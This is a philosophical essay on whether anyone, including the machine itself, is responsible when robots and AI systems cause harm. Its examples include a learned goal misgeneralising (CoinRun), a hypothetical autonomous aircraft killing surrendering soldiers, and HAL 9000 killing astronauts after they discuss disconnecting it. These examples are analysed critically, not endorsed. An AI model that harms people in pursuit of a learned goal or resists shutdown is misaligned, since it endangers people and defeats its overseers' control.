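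The premise about makers is true if "predict" means foreseeing the particular action, but a maker can often foresee roughly how frequently a machine will fail, and in what ways. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they do not guarantee that a machine will make no errors. However, a company does not need that guarantee to take precautions. It is enough to know that its robots will hit someone about once in a million trips. In another footnote, Matthias accepts that the maker might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, which already makes the gap smaller.

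Matthias's argument is strongest for robots that keep learning after delivery. It is weaker when engineers wrote the behaviour themselves. Engineers programmed the Cruise taxi to pull over after a side impact, so Cruise could hardly say that the taxi had taught itself to do it. The argument is also weaker if a robot's network stays fixed after training, because the maker can test the finished version before selling it. Such a robot may still surprise its maker, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin, but better testing might have revealed the behaviour.

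### Sparrow's weapon that chooses its own targets

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft identifies them correctly and has a reason to attack, such as the burden of guarding prisoners or the effect on other soldiers watching. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes. Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it, and rules out each candidate in turn.

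The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case the army took on that risk. More importantly, a weapon is autonomous partly because it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

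If the weapon were merely inaccurate, the commanding officer would be responsible, just as an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But the officer's orders only influence which target this aircraft chooses, and the more the aircraft really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer. The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow argues that nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

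Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it. He does not extend this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he thought were still comparable to artillery. He accepts that an army could declare the commander responsible, but thinks this would be unfair to the commander.

The argument works only if a weapon can be autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear any itself. To show that this is possible, Sparrow points to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not control but who do not fully understand what they are doing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter that denies there is a responsibility gap, uses the same example against him. If a child soldier kills civilians, most people would say that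 the officer who armed the child is responsible. Sparrow could answer that the officer is to blame for arming the child but not for the killings. Almost everyone agrees that people are responsible for deciding to use a robot, and much of the debate is about whether this makes them responsible for what the robot then does.

### Responsibility for taking a known risk

The handbook chapter argues that the distinction does not hold when someone knowingly takes a risk. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She has no control over the car at that moment, but she knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that she is responsible for the injury, and so is a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it may kill civilians. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich similarly argues that a commander who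 cannot control the harm may still control the risk of it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something might go wrong is not enough to make someone responsible for it. People who go on holiday know that criminals might rob them, but they are not responsible if it happens. This example fits robots poorly, because holidaymakers endanger only themselves and somebody else commits the crime. Driving is a stronger example for the objection. Every driver knows that cars kill people, but a careful driver with good brakes who hits someone through bad luck is not to blame. The driver with epilepsy is to blame only if it was unreasonable for her to drive. By the same reasoning, when a robot injures someone, its owner is blameworthy if the risk was unreasonable or the precautions were poor, and otherwise the injury was an accident.

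The chapter concedes that a gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm, so whether there is a gap depends heavily on how the harm is described. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that the robot dog would learn to gallop to save its battery, but anyone could have foreseen that a robot moving around a flat might run into a child. If the description is as vague as "something might go wrong", every harm is foreseeable and the requirement excludes nothing. A sensible test is whether someone could have taken a precaution based on what they foresaw. The maker could have limited the dog's speed near people without knowing why it might run, so this case does not look much like a gap.

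The chapter is less convincing about who took the risk. It names the occupant of a self-driving car as the most obvious culprit. That may be right when the occupant bought the car and turned the system on, but a robotaxi passenger knows little about the software and cannot change it. The company that chose to put the taxi on the road knows far more about the risk.

### Responsibility that comes with a role

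Some philosophers would assign responsibility by position, before any harm occurs. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine who is responsible for what a weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do.

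Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the blank check a form of scapegoating, because it blames whoever holds the highest office when no one else is to blame. They propose instead that a machine has no right to act freely, since it cannot recognise the same right in others or take the blame for violating it. A user who sends the machine out therefore lends it their own right to act and remains responsible for how the machine uses that right. They expect this responsibility to make users cautious, which would push companies to build safer machines.

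The two proposals have the same weakness. If someone accepts a role knowing its terms, it is fair to demand an explanation from them, and perhaps compensation or a resignation. But accepting the role does not make them blameworthy for a harm they took every reasonable care to prevent. A general who resigns over a robot's massacre, for example, may be acting honourably without being guilty of anything.

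Roles matter for blame when they come with tasks. If the person whose job is to monitor a delivery robot was looking at a phone when the robot reversed into a pedestrian, that person is at fault in the ordinary way. The handbook chapter makes a similar point about knowledge. A driver who runs a red light cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Likewise, a company that should have found out how its robot behaves around children cannot use its ignorance as an excuse.

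### Whether the gap is new

Even before learning machines existed, some harms were nobody's fault. Matthias himself describes a NASA technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm because the signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. The philosopher Sebastian Köhler compares robots to trained dogs and other animals that people use as instruments, and would treat the hard cases as accidents.

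Other critics think the debate idealises the past, because even before robots, accidents rarely had a clear culprit whom it was both fair and useful to punish. They may be right, but this only shows that robots did not create the problem, and it does not help a person injured by a robot who has nobody to blame.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), trace much of the disagreement to an older one about what responsibility is. On one view, a person is responsible because of facts about them, such as what they controlled and knew, and others should blame them only if those facts hold. Sparrow and Himmelreich both argue this way, although they reach opposite conclusions. On the other view, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, our practices of blaming, resenting and forgiving determine who is responsible. Oimann and Tollon attribute this second view to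 Daniel Tigard, who argues that there is no gap because these practices can adapt to new technology. They found no author who holds the second view and believes in the gap.

Defenders of the second view have to explain how a whole society could be wrong about blame. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, that would not make the children responsible. Defenders reply that a reaction also has to be fitting, but then they have to say what makes blame fitting, which is hard to do without mentioning control and knowledge again.

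The handbook chapter argues that even if a gap existed, it would be tolerable. Engineers can often stop a fault from recurring without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm the worth of someone who died. But a funeral does not tell grieving relatives who was responsible or what the reasons were, and Sparrow says they are entitled to know both.

### Whether finding the robot's objective would close the gap

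Investigators might find that the robot dog ran into the child because the maker's reward function gave points for distance covered per battery charge and took none away for collisions. In that case there is no responsibility gap, because the maker specified the objective and left out an obvious penalty.

They might instead find that the maker had penalised collisions heavily, but that the dog had learned to avoid only tall things because every obstacle in training was at least a metre tall. Nobody chose that goal, so whether anyone is to blame depends on whether the maker should have tested the dog around children before selling it as a toy. Or the dog's objective may have been fine and its camera dirty, in which case the investigators would investigate whoever was supposed to clean it.

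In each case the finding directs investigators towards a human decision, but blame still depends on what people knew, or should have known, before the accident. The objective of Matthias's elevator is known, because its manufacturer designed it to minimise waiting times. Matthias still finds a responsibility gap, since the manufacturer could not predict that this objective would strand an executive. Sparrow's example also stipulates that the aircraft had reasons, and he lists what they might have been.

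Oimann and Tollon also reject the idea that engineers could solve the problem by making systems transparent and tracing every cause. The handbook chapter contrasts a true responsibility gap, where nobody is to blame, with stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where somebody is to blame but you don't know who. Identifying the robot's objective can therefore reveal a culprit whom nobody had noticed, but only if there is one.

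A finding about the robot's objective may come too late to make anyone responsible for the first child's collision, but it can make the maker responsible for a later one. Once investigators report that the robot dog gallops to save its battery, its maker can no longer call the next collision unforeseeable. If the maker keeps selling the dog unchanged, the maker is knowingly taking the risk.

Matthias has since looked beyond prediction. The Irish Times (2023) reported him as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

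### The wish to punish someone

Insurance or strict liability can pay the victim even if nobody was at fault. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that when someone causes a moral harm, people also look for a wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more such harms, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that make blame appropriate, and many makers will not deserve punishment either. Danaher calls this mismatch between the desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it the *retribution gap*.

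Danaher supports the claim about desire with experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off. In studies by Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley, people also based punishments more on how blameworthy the offender was than on what would deter others. The claim about makers depends on Danaher's view that retribution requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, and that ordinary carelessness is not enough. A maker could therefore owe compensation for a careless mistake without deserving punishment. Danaher's claim is that it will become harder to establish that makers deserve punishment as robots act more independently, not that they never deserve it.

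Someone who believes in retribution might see no problem in such a case, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it, but Danaher worries that frustrated people may pick a scapegoat. Companies could also exploit the way people assign blame by building robots that look human enough to attract it. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, replies that the desire for retribution does not justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame, and that people should take responsibility for managing that desire, much as they should for their implicit biases.

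### Whom people blame in experiments

Sparrow assumed that people would find it hard to blame a machine. Kneer and Christen (2024) tested this in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, using a version of his own example. They recruited 398 people online and kept the 307 who passed their checks: 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. Everyone read about a General Smith who sends an aircraft to attack an enemy metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others read that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

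Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general each were for the deaths. The ratings of wrongness did not differ significantly between the human and the AI pilot (p = 0.207), but they differed slightly between countries. In a 2023 draft of the study, Kneer and Christen reported that people showed "a considerable willingness" to hold autonomous systems morally responsible.

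This is evidence against Sparrow's assumption, but the story may have encouraged the result. Participants read that the AI makes its own decisions and were then asked to rate its moral responsibility. People who read about a real accident involving a company and its engineers might blame them instead.

Earlier results are mixed on whether people blame machines less than humans. Kneer and Christen cite work by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans who broke the same moral norms, and several other studies in which people blamed machines as much as humans or more. Danaher describes an experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. So an account of a robot's aims can affect how much people blame it, even if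 the account has no bearing on whether the robot is a proper target of blame.

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) found that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences but did not think this would deter anyone or achieve retribution. They were also unwilling to let robots own assets, which a robot would need to pay a fine. This fits Danaher's prediction that punishing machines will leave people dissatisfied.

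These experiments show where people are likely to place blame, which matters to a company that might be tempted to shift it. If responsibility depends on control and knowledge, the experiments are not evidence that robots deserve blame.

### Harms with many contributors

Danaher also thinks that blame will be diluted because large teams build robots and no single member controls the result. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*, which is different from a responsibility gap. On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, and nearly 200 people died. A crew member had gone to sleep without closing the doors, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design made things worse. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out how much each had contributed.

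The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to calculate this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). Take one contribution to a harm and count the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the harm depended on that contribution alone. If the number is *k*, the contribution's *degree of responsibility* is

1 / (*k* + 1).

Suppose two programs each order a warehouse robot's arm to swing left, and either order is enough to make it hit a worker. Cancelling one order would not prevent the injury, because the other would still move the arm. A simple test of whether the injury would have happened anyway therefore clears both programs, which is absurd. But if one order were absent, the injury would depend on the other, so under Chockler and Halpern's definition *k* is 1 for each order and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If only one program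 had given the order, *k* would be 0 and the order's degree of responsibility would be 1.

The same formula works for a committee. Suppose seven managers vote on whether to release a robot, and approval takes four votes. If all seven vote yes, three others would have to switch to no before any one manager's vote was decisive, so each manager has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. If the vote is four to three in favor, each of the four who voted yes has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 7/4 in the first case and 4 in the second, so they are not shares of the blame or compensation.

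Involving more people therefore does not always reduce each person's responsibility. If any one of those people would have kept the ferry afloat by doing their job, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. This degree measures only causation, so it is the same for a manager who wanted someone to get hurt as for one who misread the safety report.

### Computing degrees from the robots' own messages

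Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, built software that computes such degrees for groups of robots, AI programs and human supervisors that send each other commands. Each sender signs its messages cryptographically, and each message must cite the earlier messages it responds to and state its intended effect. The system seals the messages into a record where later alterations can be detected, so the company, its insurer and a regulator can all check the same copy.

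After an injury, Audita traces these citations back from the harm and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. If a safety lock had blocked one of the two orders to the robot's arm, that order would get a degree of 0 and the other would get 1. For the remaining messages, Audita finds the smallest set whose change would have prevented the harm. It bases the degree on the size of that set and the number of other messages it had to hold fixed. When neither order is blocked, Audita has to change both, so each gets 1/2. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to stop, also counts as a possible cause. Audita then reruns the episode without each possible cause and reports only those whose removal lowers the risk of the harm.

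Audita also checks whether each sender had a duty and breached it. Someone has to write the list of duties beforehand. Audita classifies a sender as culpable only if the sender breached a duty and contributed to the harm.

The guarantees assume that investigators can rerun the system exactly, that all communication between its members goes through the record, and that nobody steals a signing key. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some responsibility but did not wrongly blame anyone in 1,200 simulated cases. If investigators cannot rerun the programs exactly, Audita's conclusions become statistical.

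In one set of tests, Du and Chen used language models that solved school mathematics problems together, and measured how far the degrees of responsibility each method assigned were from the correct ones. The version of Audita without access to the right answers had an average error of 0.159, against 0.589 for a language model that read the log and named a culprit. In 138 of 145 failures, at least two members of the group shared responsibility. The proportion is this high partly because Du and Chen had given one member the duty to catch the others' mistakes.

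They also simulated more than 1,000 incidents in a facility with several robots, using patterns from 42 public records of real robot accidents. Audita recovered the correct degrees exactly. Those degrees came from the same theory of causation, so the result shows that the software calculates correctly, but it is not evidence that the theory matches what people mean by responsibility. A more telling test used 300 accidents with no culprit. Audita never named one, while the language models always did, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a moving robot struck a maintenance worker because nobody had sent the order to stop. Audita attributed all of them to the missing order and not to the robot.

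None of this work used physical robots. Each additional candidate cause doubles the computation, and Audita can handle about eight in one second. On ordinary logs that nobody can rerun, a reduced version identified the responsible program 41 percent of the time, no better than the language models.

A finding of culpability depends heavily on the list of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding flipped in 69.8 percent of cases. Whoever writes the list therefore strongly influences who gets blamed. A machine on the list has a "duty" only in the sense that someone wrote a rule for it, so when a robot breaches one, investigators should ask who built the robot and who approved it for use.

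In a result that bears on Matthias's argument, Du and Chen also prove that if a sender can follow every rule and still make an honest mistake, no check based on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch every harmful mistake. Audita is designed to clear everyone who followed the rules, so a robot that kept all its registered duties and still hurt someone would be listed as a cause of the injury, but nobody would be found culpable unless someone else had breached a duty.

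Audita also does not establish what a robot was aiming at. The message format requires each sender to state the effect it is committing to, but "arm moves left" does not show why the arm moved. If the careful and the hostile warehouse robots both signed the command to drive past the worker and both hit him, they would get the same degree of responsibility. If the rule was to stay a metre away from people, both would also have broken it, although only one was trying to hit him.

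## Whether a machine can be morally responsible

If nobody at the shop or the manufacturer deserves blame for Ana's broken wrist, the only candidate left is the robot that pushed her. Most philosophers rule it out, arguing that a morally responsible agent needs certain capacities and that no machine has them.

They agree much less about what the capacities are. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) lists the usual candidates as personhood, autonomy, self-awareness or consciousness, sensitivity to moral reasons, and the ability to feel emotions. Most people who debate this list still think that present-day robots don't meet it. The claim that no robot ever could is stronger. Brey (2014) comes close to it, predicting that future robots may be able to deliberate about moral questions but will probably still lack important features of human agents. The claim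 about present-day robots is enough to clear the robot that pushed Ana of moral responsibility, while the stronger claim would mean that no amount of engineering could make a robot responsible.

We can test a proposed condition for moral responsibility on cases that people mostly agree about. Toddlers, dogs and people with severe dementia are not to blame for the harm they do, and ordinary adults usually are. A condition is too strict if it excuses most adults and too lax if it counts a thermostat as responsible. Psychopaths and companies are harder to classify, which is why both keep coming up in this debate.

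### Control over one's conduct

In *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, Dennett (1997) credited the chess computer Deep Blue with beating Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match, because none of its designers had found the winning moves. Kasparov went on to win the match, and nobody thought his teachers had beaten Deep Blue. So a machine can be the one that did something even though people gave it the ability to do it.

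Dennett thought moral responsibility required more than this. The essay, which the MIT Press Reader republished as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), adds a requirement he calls *higher-order intentionality*. The agent must be able to have beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. Deep Blue never searched the same line of play twice, but only because its designers had built it that way. It could not notice, criticise and change a flaw in how it judged positions. The shop robot has the same limitation. Its planner can weigh waiting against pushing, but it cannot assess whether it gives speed too much weight. Blame is partly a demand to do better, so it seems pointless to blame an agent that cannot examine what it is doing.

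Habit is a hard case for this requirement. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, points out that people often drive without being aware of every press of the brake. A driver who hits a cyclist while driving out of habit may well be to blame, even though she was not reflecting on her desires at the time. The reply is that she could have reflected. Responsibility requires the capacity to reflect, but the agent need not use it on each occasion.

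Dennett's example of a machine that would meet the requirement is HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills four astronauts after the crew discuss disconnecting it. He then looks for excuses for HAL, which may have gone mad under the strain of the mission, been brainwashed by its trainers, or acted in self-defence. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL would have been assault, not murder, because the astronaut only moved its memory units out of reach and someone could have put them back. But HAL may not have known that.

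Excuses like these make sense only for an agent that would otherwise be responsible. A falling tree doesn't need an excuse such as self-defence, because it can't be responsible for harm. Someone who says that the shop robot "can't be blamed" because its camera was dirty is treating it as something that could be blamed if its camera were clean.

Some philosophers set a lower standard for control. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that an artificial agent acts freely if its behaviour is not fully determined and it could have chosen differently. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, replies that acting at random is not the same as choosing. A person who rolls a die to decide whom to hurt is responsible because she chose to use the die and follow the result, whereas a robot that picks between two actions at random does so because its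 designers programmed it to.

### Understanding moral reasons

A responsible agent also has to be able to recognise that something is wrong and act accordingly. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) argues that no program can do this. A robot might offer to carry a stranger's heavy shopping, but the stranger's sore arms would only trigger an instruction, not give the robot a reason to help. Véliz's real example is the software that for-profit colleges in the United States use to find customers. It looks for people in the poorest postal codes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, without ever considering whether it is right to prey on them, whereas a person in that job could be ashamed of it and resign.

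According to Véliz, programmers can give a machine only substitutes for moral reasons. If they tell a robot never to make people cry, it will refuse to vaccinate children. They can add an exception for vaccination, but there will always be another case they did not foresee.

Semler thinks that a machine could in principle respond to moral reasons. To do so, it would have to notice the morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an action, and be ready to act differently if they change. None of these abilities obviously requires a human brain. In Semler's example, Aleks can go home by a short path on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one on which nobody gets hurt. He has to see that someone would be injured, count this against the short path, and be able to take the longer one because of it.

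Someone can act on reasons without understanding them, for example by following a moral rulebook by rote. Semler's account of understanding uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, give the reasons for the conclusion, and do the last two in similar but new cases.

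Robots that run on language models make this a practical question, because such models can often do everything on Hills's list in conversation. Semler accepts that some existing AI systems use moral concepts accurately, but does not think that using them is enough to have them. Having them might also require being able to recombine them freely, as anyone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary can also think that cats are cute and dogs are scary.

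But a robot's words may have little influence on its movements. Suppose the shop robot explains very well why it is wrong to push people. Investigators could rerun the moment before it pushed Ana with a stack of wine glasses in her place. If the robot waits for the glasses but pushes Ana, her safety does not control how it moves its arm.

If the robot waits for people too, that is some evidence in its favour, but it may do so only because a programmer wrote a penalty for contact. The investigators could then test harms that involve no contact. A robot with only that penalty would still park a trolley across a fire exit while people were inside. A robot that kept the exit clear, although nothing in its training covered exits, would be behaving much more like an agent that understands why hurting people is wrong. Véliz would presumably say that it was following a better substitute. At some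 point that reply no longer depends on anything the robot does, and the dispute becomes about feeling.

### Consciousness and feeling

In the philosophy of mind, a *zombie* is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. Véliz describes *moral zombies*, which give to charity and betray their friends as people do, but never feel guilt, sympathy or pain. She argues that moral zombies could not be moral agents, and that algorithms resemble them in the few tasks where algorithms replace people.

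Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and it moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the reason she gave, since it has no idea what hurting is. The agent need not have felt the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because of other pains they have felt. But for something that has never felt anything, values are only items on a list with numbers attached. Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally.

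Semler answers that when people think about somebody else's pain, they rely less on how pain feels than on what anyone could know about it: that people in pain want it to stop, that causing it is bad, and that it changes how people behave. An agent with no experiences could know all of that, which would be enough for it to work out its obligations. Similarly, a blind person can have the concept of red and reason about it correctly without having seen it. Semler does accept that a moral agent needs *access consciousness*, which means that information in one part of its mind is available to others, such as memory and reasoning, but a zombie would have that too.

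Véliz could reply that knowing about pain is different from caring about it. Semler's account of desire is meant to answer this objection. On a popular view, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. For example, someone can want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. If caring requires only this kind of desire, a robot cares about people's safety whenever it reliably avoids actions it expects to hurt them, but if caring is partly a feeling, good behaviour cannot show that a robot cares. Semler's view explains more easily why people act as they do. However, people seem to want someone who has hurt them to feel bad about it, which fits Véliz's view better.

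Human cases do not settle the matter. A person born unable to feel bodily pain can be to blame for breaking someone's wrist, but she still knows fear and grief, so she is no moral zombie. Psychopaths feel little guilt or sympathy, and Véliz takes them as evidence that intelligence without moral emotion does not produce moral agency. Semler suggests that they may be bad moral agents who know what is wrong but lack the motivation to avoid it, or that some other deficit explains their behaviour. Each side interprets psychopaths according to its own theory, so the example adds little.

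Véliz also worries that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, bought and supervised them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. That is a good reason to be slow to call a machine responsible. But it concerns the effects of calling the machine responsible, and it would apply even if the machine really were.

### Whether a programmed history rules out ownership of values

Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot could have all the capacities needed for moral agency and still not be responsible, because of how it got them. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's account, in which someone's autonomy depends on their history as well as their present abilities. They conclude that because robots are engineered, they cannot have the kind of autonomy that responsibility requires.

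Suppose a human colleague, Ben, had pushed Ana because a hypnotist had secretly planted in him an overwhelming desire to get boxes onto shelves. Nobody forced Ben, and he did what he wanted, but few people would blame him because the desire was not his own. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this kind of manipulation *covert nonconstraining control*. Courtenage argues that designing a machine has the same effect, because designers determine what it will want and how it will choose. The machine could not free itself by rewriting its own program, because it would judge which changes to make by standards that its design had given it.

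Suppose instead that Ben's parents, rather than a hypnotist, had planned his character before he was born. They wanted a ruthless salesman, so they chose his school and friends to make him one, and praised him whenever he got his way by shoving others aside. At thirty he shoves Ana. Most people would blame him, although some would make allowances for his childhood. Courtenage's regress applies to Ben too, since he can judge his upbringing only with the judgement it gave him. If he is still to blame, then being designed by others is not always an excuse.

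There are several ways to explain why the hypnotist's influence excuses Ben and his parents' influence does not. Dennett proposes that education becomes brainwashing when someone can no longer think for themselves, so that new evidence and good arguments no longer move them. Ben at thirty can listen to Ana and be ashamed, but the hypnotised Ben cannot, at least until the desire wears off. On this account, history matters only because of what it leaves the agent able to do, and a programmed robot that could reconsider its values would be no less responsible than Ben at thirty. Dennett accepts this consequence. He imagines a machine whose memories of a past life are entirely invented, and says it would have the same moral standing as a real person with the same abilities and character.

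A defender of the history argument could answer that parents only influence how a child turns out, while engineers determine how a robot does. That is true of many robots, but the difference is one of degree. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) describes praise and blame as a way people program one another. This programming is weak because people can still change course, but a sufficiently complex robot might be weakly programmed too. Courtenage makes a similar exception for a robot whose engineers give it only the general goal of making people happy and leave it to learn how. Such a loose design might leave the robot free enough to be responsible, though Courtenage does not say how loose it would have to be.

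The hypnotism example also differs from robot design because the hypnotist overrode values Ben already had. Part of what seems wrong is that the push did not come from the man his friends knew. A new robot has no earlier values for its designers to override, so the comparison between design and manipulation is weaker than Courtenage needs.

Learned goals also fit the argument badly because they can arise without anyone planting them. The CoinRun agent picked up its goal of running right by accident in training. If robots lack responsibility because somebody manipulated them, a robot with an accidental goal should be a stronger candidate for responsibility than one that does what its makers intended. But an accident does not make a goal the robot's own, just as a brain tumour that changes someone's desires does not make those desires more truly theirs. It seems more promising to ask whether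 the robot can assess its goal and give it up for good reasons, which is the previous condition.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, asks whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Whether the program is responsible is a separate question from whether its designer is. Parents who raise a child to shove people remain responsible for having done so even after the child becomes responsible for his own conduct. Likewise, if a robot deserved some blame, its makers would not necessarily deserve less.

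### The analogy with companies

People often blame companies, which are neither human nor conscious. If a company can be responsible, perhaps a machine can be too. The philosopher Christian List has developed this comparison. As Gogoshin summarises it, List requires a responsible agent to be able to make moral judgements about its choices and respond correctly to them, to get the information those judgements need, and to have enough control to choose between its options. A company can meet the first requirement through an ethics committee or a compliance department. List therefore sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not meet it through one of its components, though whether a given machine does is a question of fact.

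Courtenage compares an intelligent machine to a chemicals company that dumps waste in a river to save money. The company has procedures for comparing its options, it has plans and budgets that represent its goals and circumstances, and it has policies that define harm. It can therefore weigh clean disposal against the cost and choose to pollute. An intelligent machine can have counterparts to all of these features, such as a planner, stored data and a coded definition of harm.

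People boycott the company although they know that it feels nothing. Courtenage takes this as evidence that consciousness is not necessary for responsibility. Consciousness is not sufficient either, since small children and people with dementia are conscious but not responsible.

But companies are made of people. Directors who come to care about the river can rewrite the company's goals, and that concern does not come from the company's design. A machine's users, supervisors and developers are not parts of it. They can change its goals from outside, as a mechanic can change an engine, but their judgement does not become the machine's. For Courtenage, this is why a company can be responsible and a machine designed for a fixed goal cannot.

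The same fact weakens the argument about consciousness. Semler, who would welcome the argument's conclusion, notes that a company has conscious members. When it polluted the river, somebody in it could have pictured the dead fish and felt bad. Some philosophers think this is what makes the company a fit target for blame. A company whose directors and staff were all AI programs would be a much closer comparison to a machine, and it is far from obvious that people would still blame that company once they knew.

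Another proposal is that a robot and the people around it might form a *hybrid agent* that is responsible as a group. A warehouse robot, for example, would share responsibility with its operator and dispatcher. Hakli and Mäkelä reject this, arguing that if a robot cannot be a moral agent by itself, it cannot be partly responsible as a member of a group. A lorry makes a big difference to what a haulage firm can do, but people don't assign it part of the firm's blame.

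List also separates responsibility from rights. Even if some current machines met his conditions for responsibility, he would not give them the protections that people have, because they lack consciousness. This separation is unusual, since human beings generally have both. How the law treats companies, and whether it could treat robots the same way, depends on other considerations.

### Responsibility in a limited sense

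Another response is to accept that machines lack full moral responsibility and look for something less that they could have. Floridi and Sanders separate responsibility from *accountability*. An agent is accountable for a good or bad event if it is the source of that event, and responsible only if it also had the right kind of intentions. Accountability in this sense is not the duty to give an account of what happened, which only people and institutions have. They call the result "mindless morality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they model it on dogs, which can do good, as in search and rescue, or do damage, such as wrecking the furniture. Owners correct a destructive dog without thinking it guilty.

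In Floridi and Sanders's theory, whether something counts as a moral agent depends on the level at which one describes it. The shop robot is not an agent when described as a set of circuits. At a higher level of description, it interacts with its surroundings, changes its state without waiting for a prompt, and adapts its rules to experience. Floridi and Sanders require only those three features, so a learning robot would qualify as a moral agent. If it behaves badly, people can modify or delete it.

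Modifying a dangerous robot is sensible, but it is not clear what the word "moral" adds, since engineers also modify bridges without calling them moral agents. Véliz objects that morality is a matter of evaluation, so calling something a moral agent already implies that praise and blame fit it. Deborah Johnson, another critic, fears that this way of talking draws attention away from the people who made and deployed the machine and leaves open who should make amends. Floridi and Sanders saw an advantage in being able to deal with a harmful machine even when nobody can work out which human was at fault, but engineers can do that without calling the machine a moral agent. Philosophers are still assessing the theory, including Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (2026).

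In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) asks which of the ways people hold each other responsible could extend to machines. He uses David Shoemaker's division of responsibility into three kinds. *Attributability* concerns what an act shows about someone's character, *answerability* concerns the judgement behind the act, and *accountability* concerns the regard it shows for others. People can have one kind without another, so a machine might too.

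Suppose the shop robot can report that it pushed Ana because it assigned a penalty of four points to waiting and one point to pushing. It is then answerable in a limited sense, since someone can ask for its judgement, find it mistaken and correct it. It is not accountable in Shoemaker's sense unless it is capable of regard for Ana. Tigard admits that what he describes falls short of the responsibility people ascribe to one another. He also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on an AI system more intelligent than the people applying them.

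Gogoshin goes further and argues that some robots could be responsible by the standard people apply to each other. Nobody can see another person's reasons, so people praise and blame each other for their behaviour. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he would rather stay in a sports bar, his friend's resentment hurts, and he may keep his promises in future to avoid it. This practice doesn't require him to understand why promises matter. Gogoshin concludes that a responsible agent is one that can reliably behave as the moral rules of its society require, and that a robot could do this.

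Gogoshin holds that adults who constantly break moral rules lack the capacity that responsibility requires. A robot whose policy is to push whoever blocks the shelf would lack it too, so it would not be responsible for pushing Ana. Strangely, a well-behaved robot that pushed someone once in ten years would be responsible. The view therefore suits rare lapses better than bad policies, though bad policies are what most worry people about machines.

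The argument also depends on reasons being hidden, as they mostly are in human beings. But an investigator can sometimes read a robot's cost function, or change one fact and run the program again, and then there is less excuse for judging the robot by its behaviour alone.

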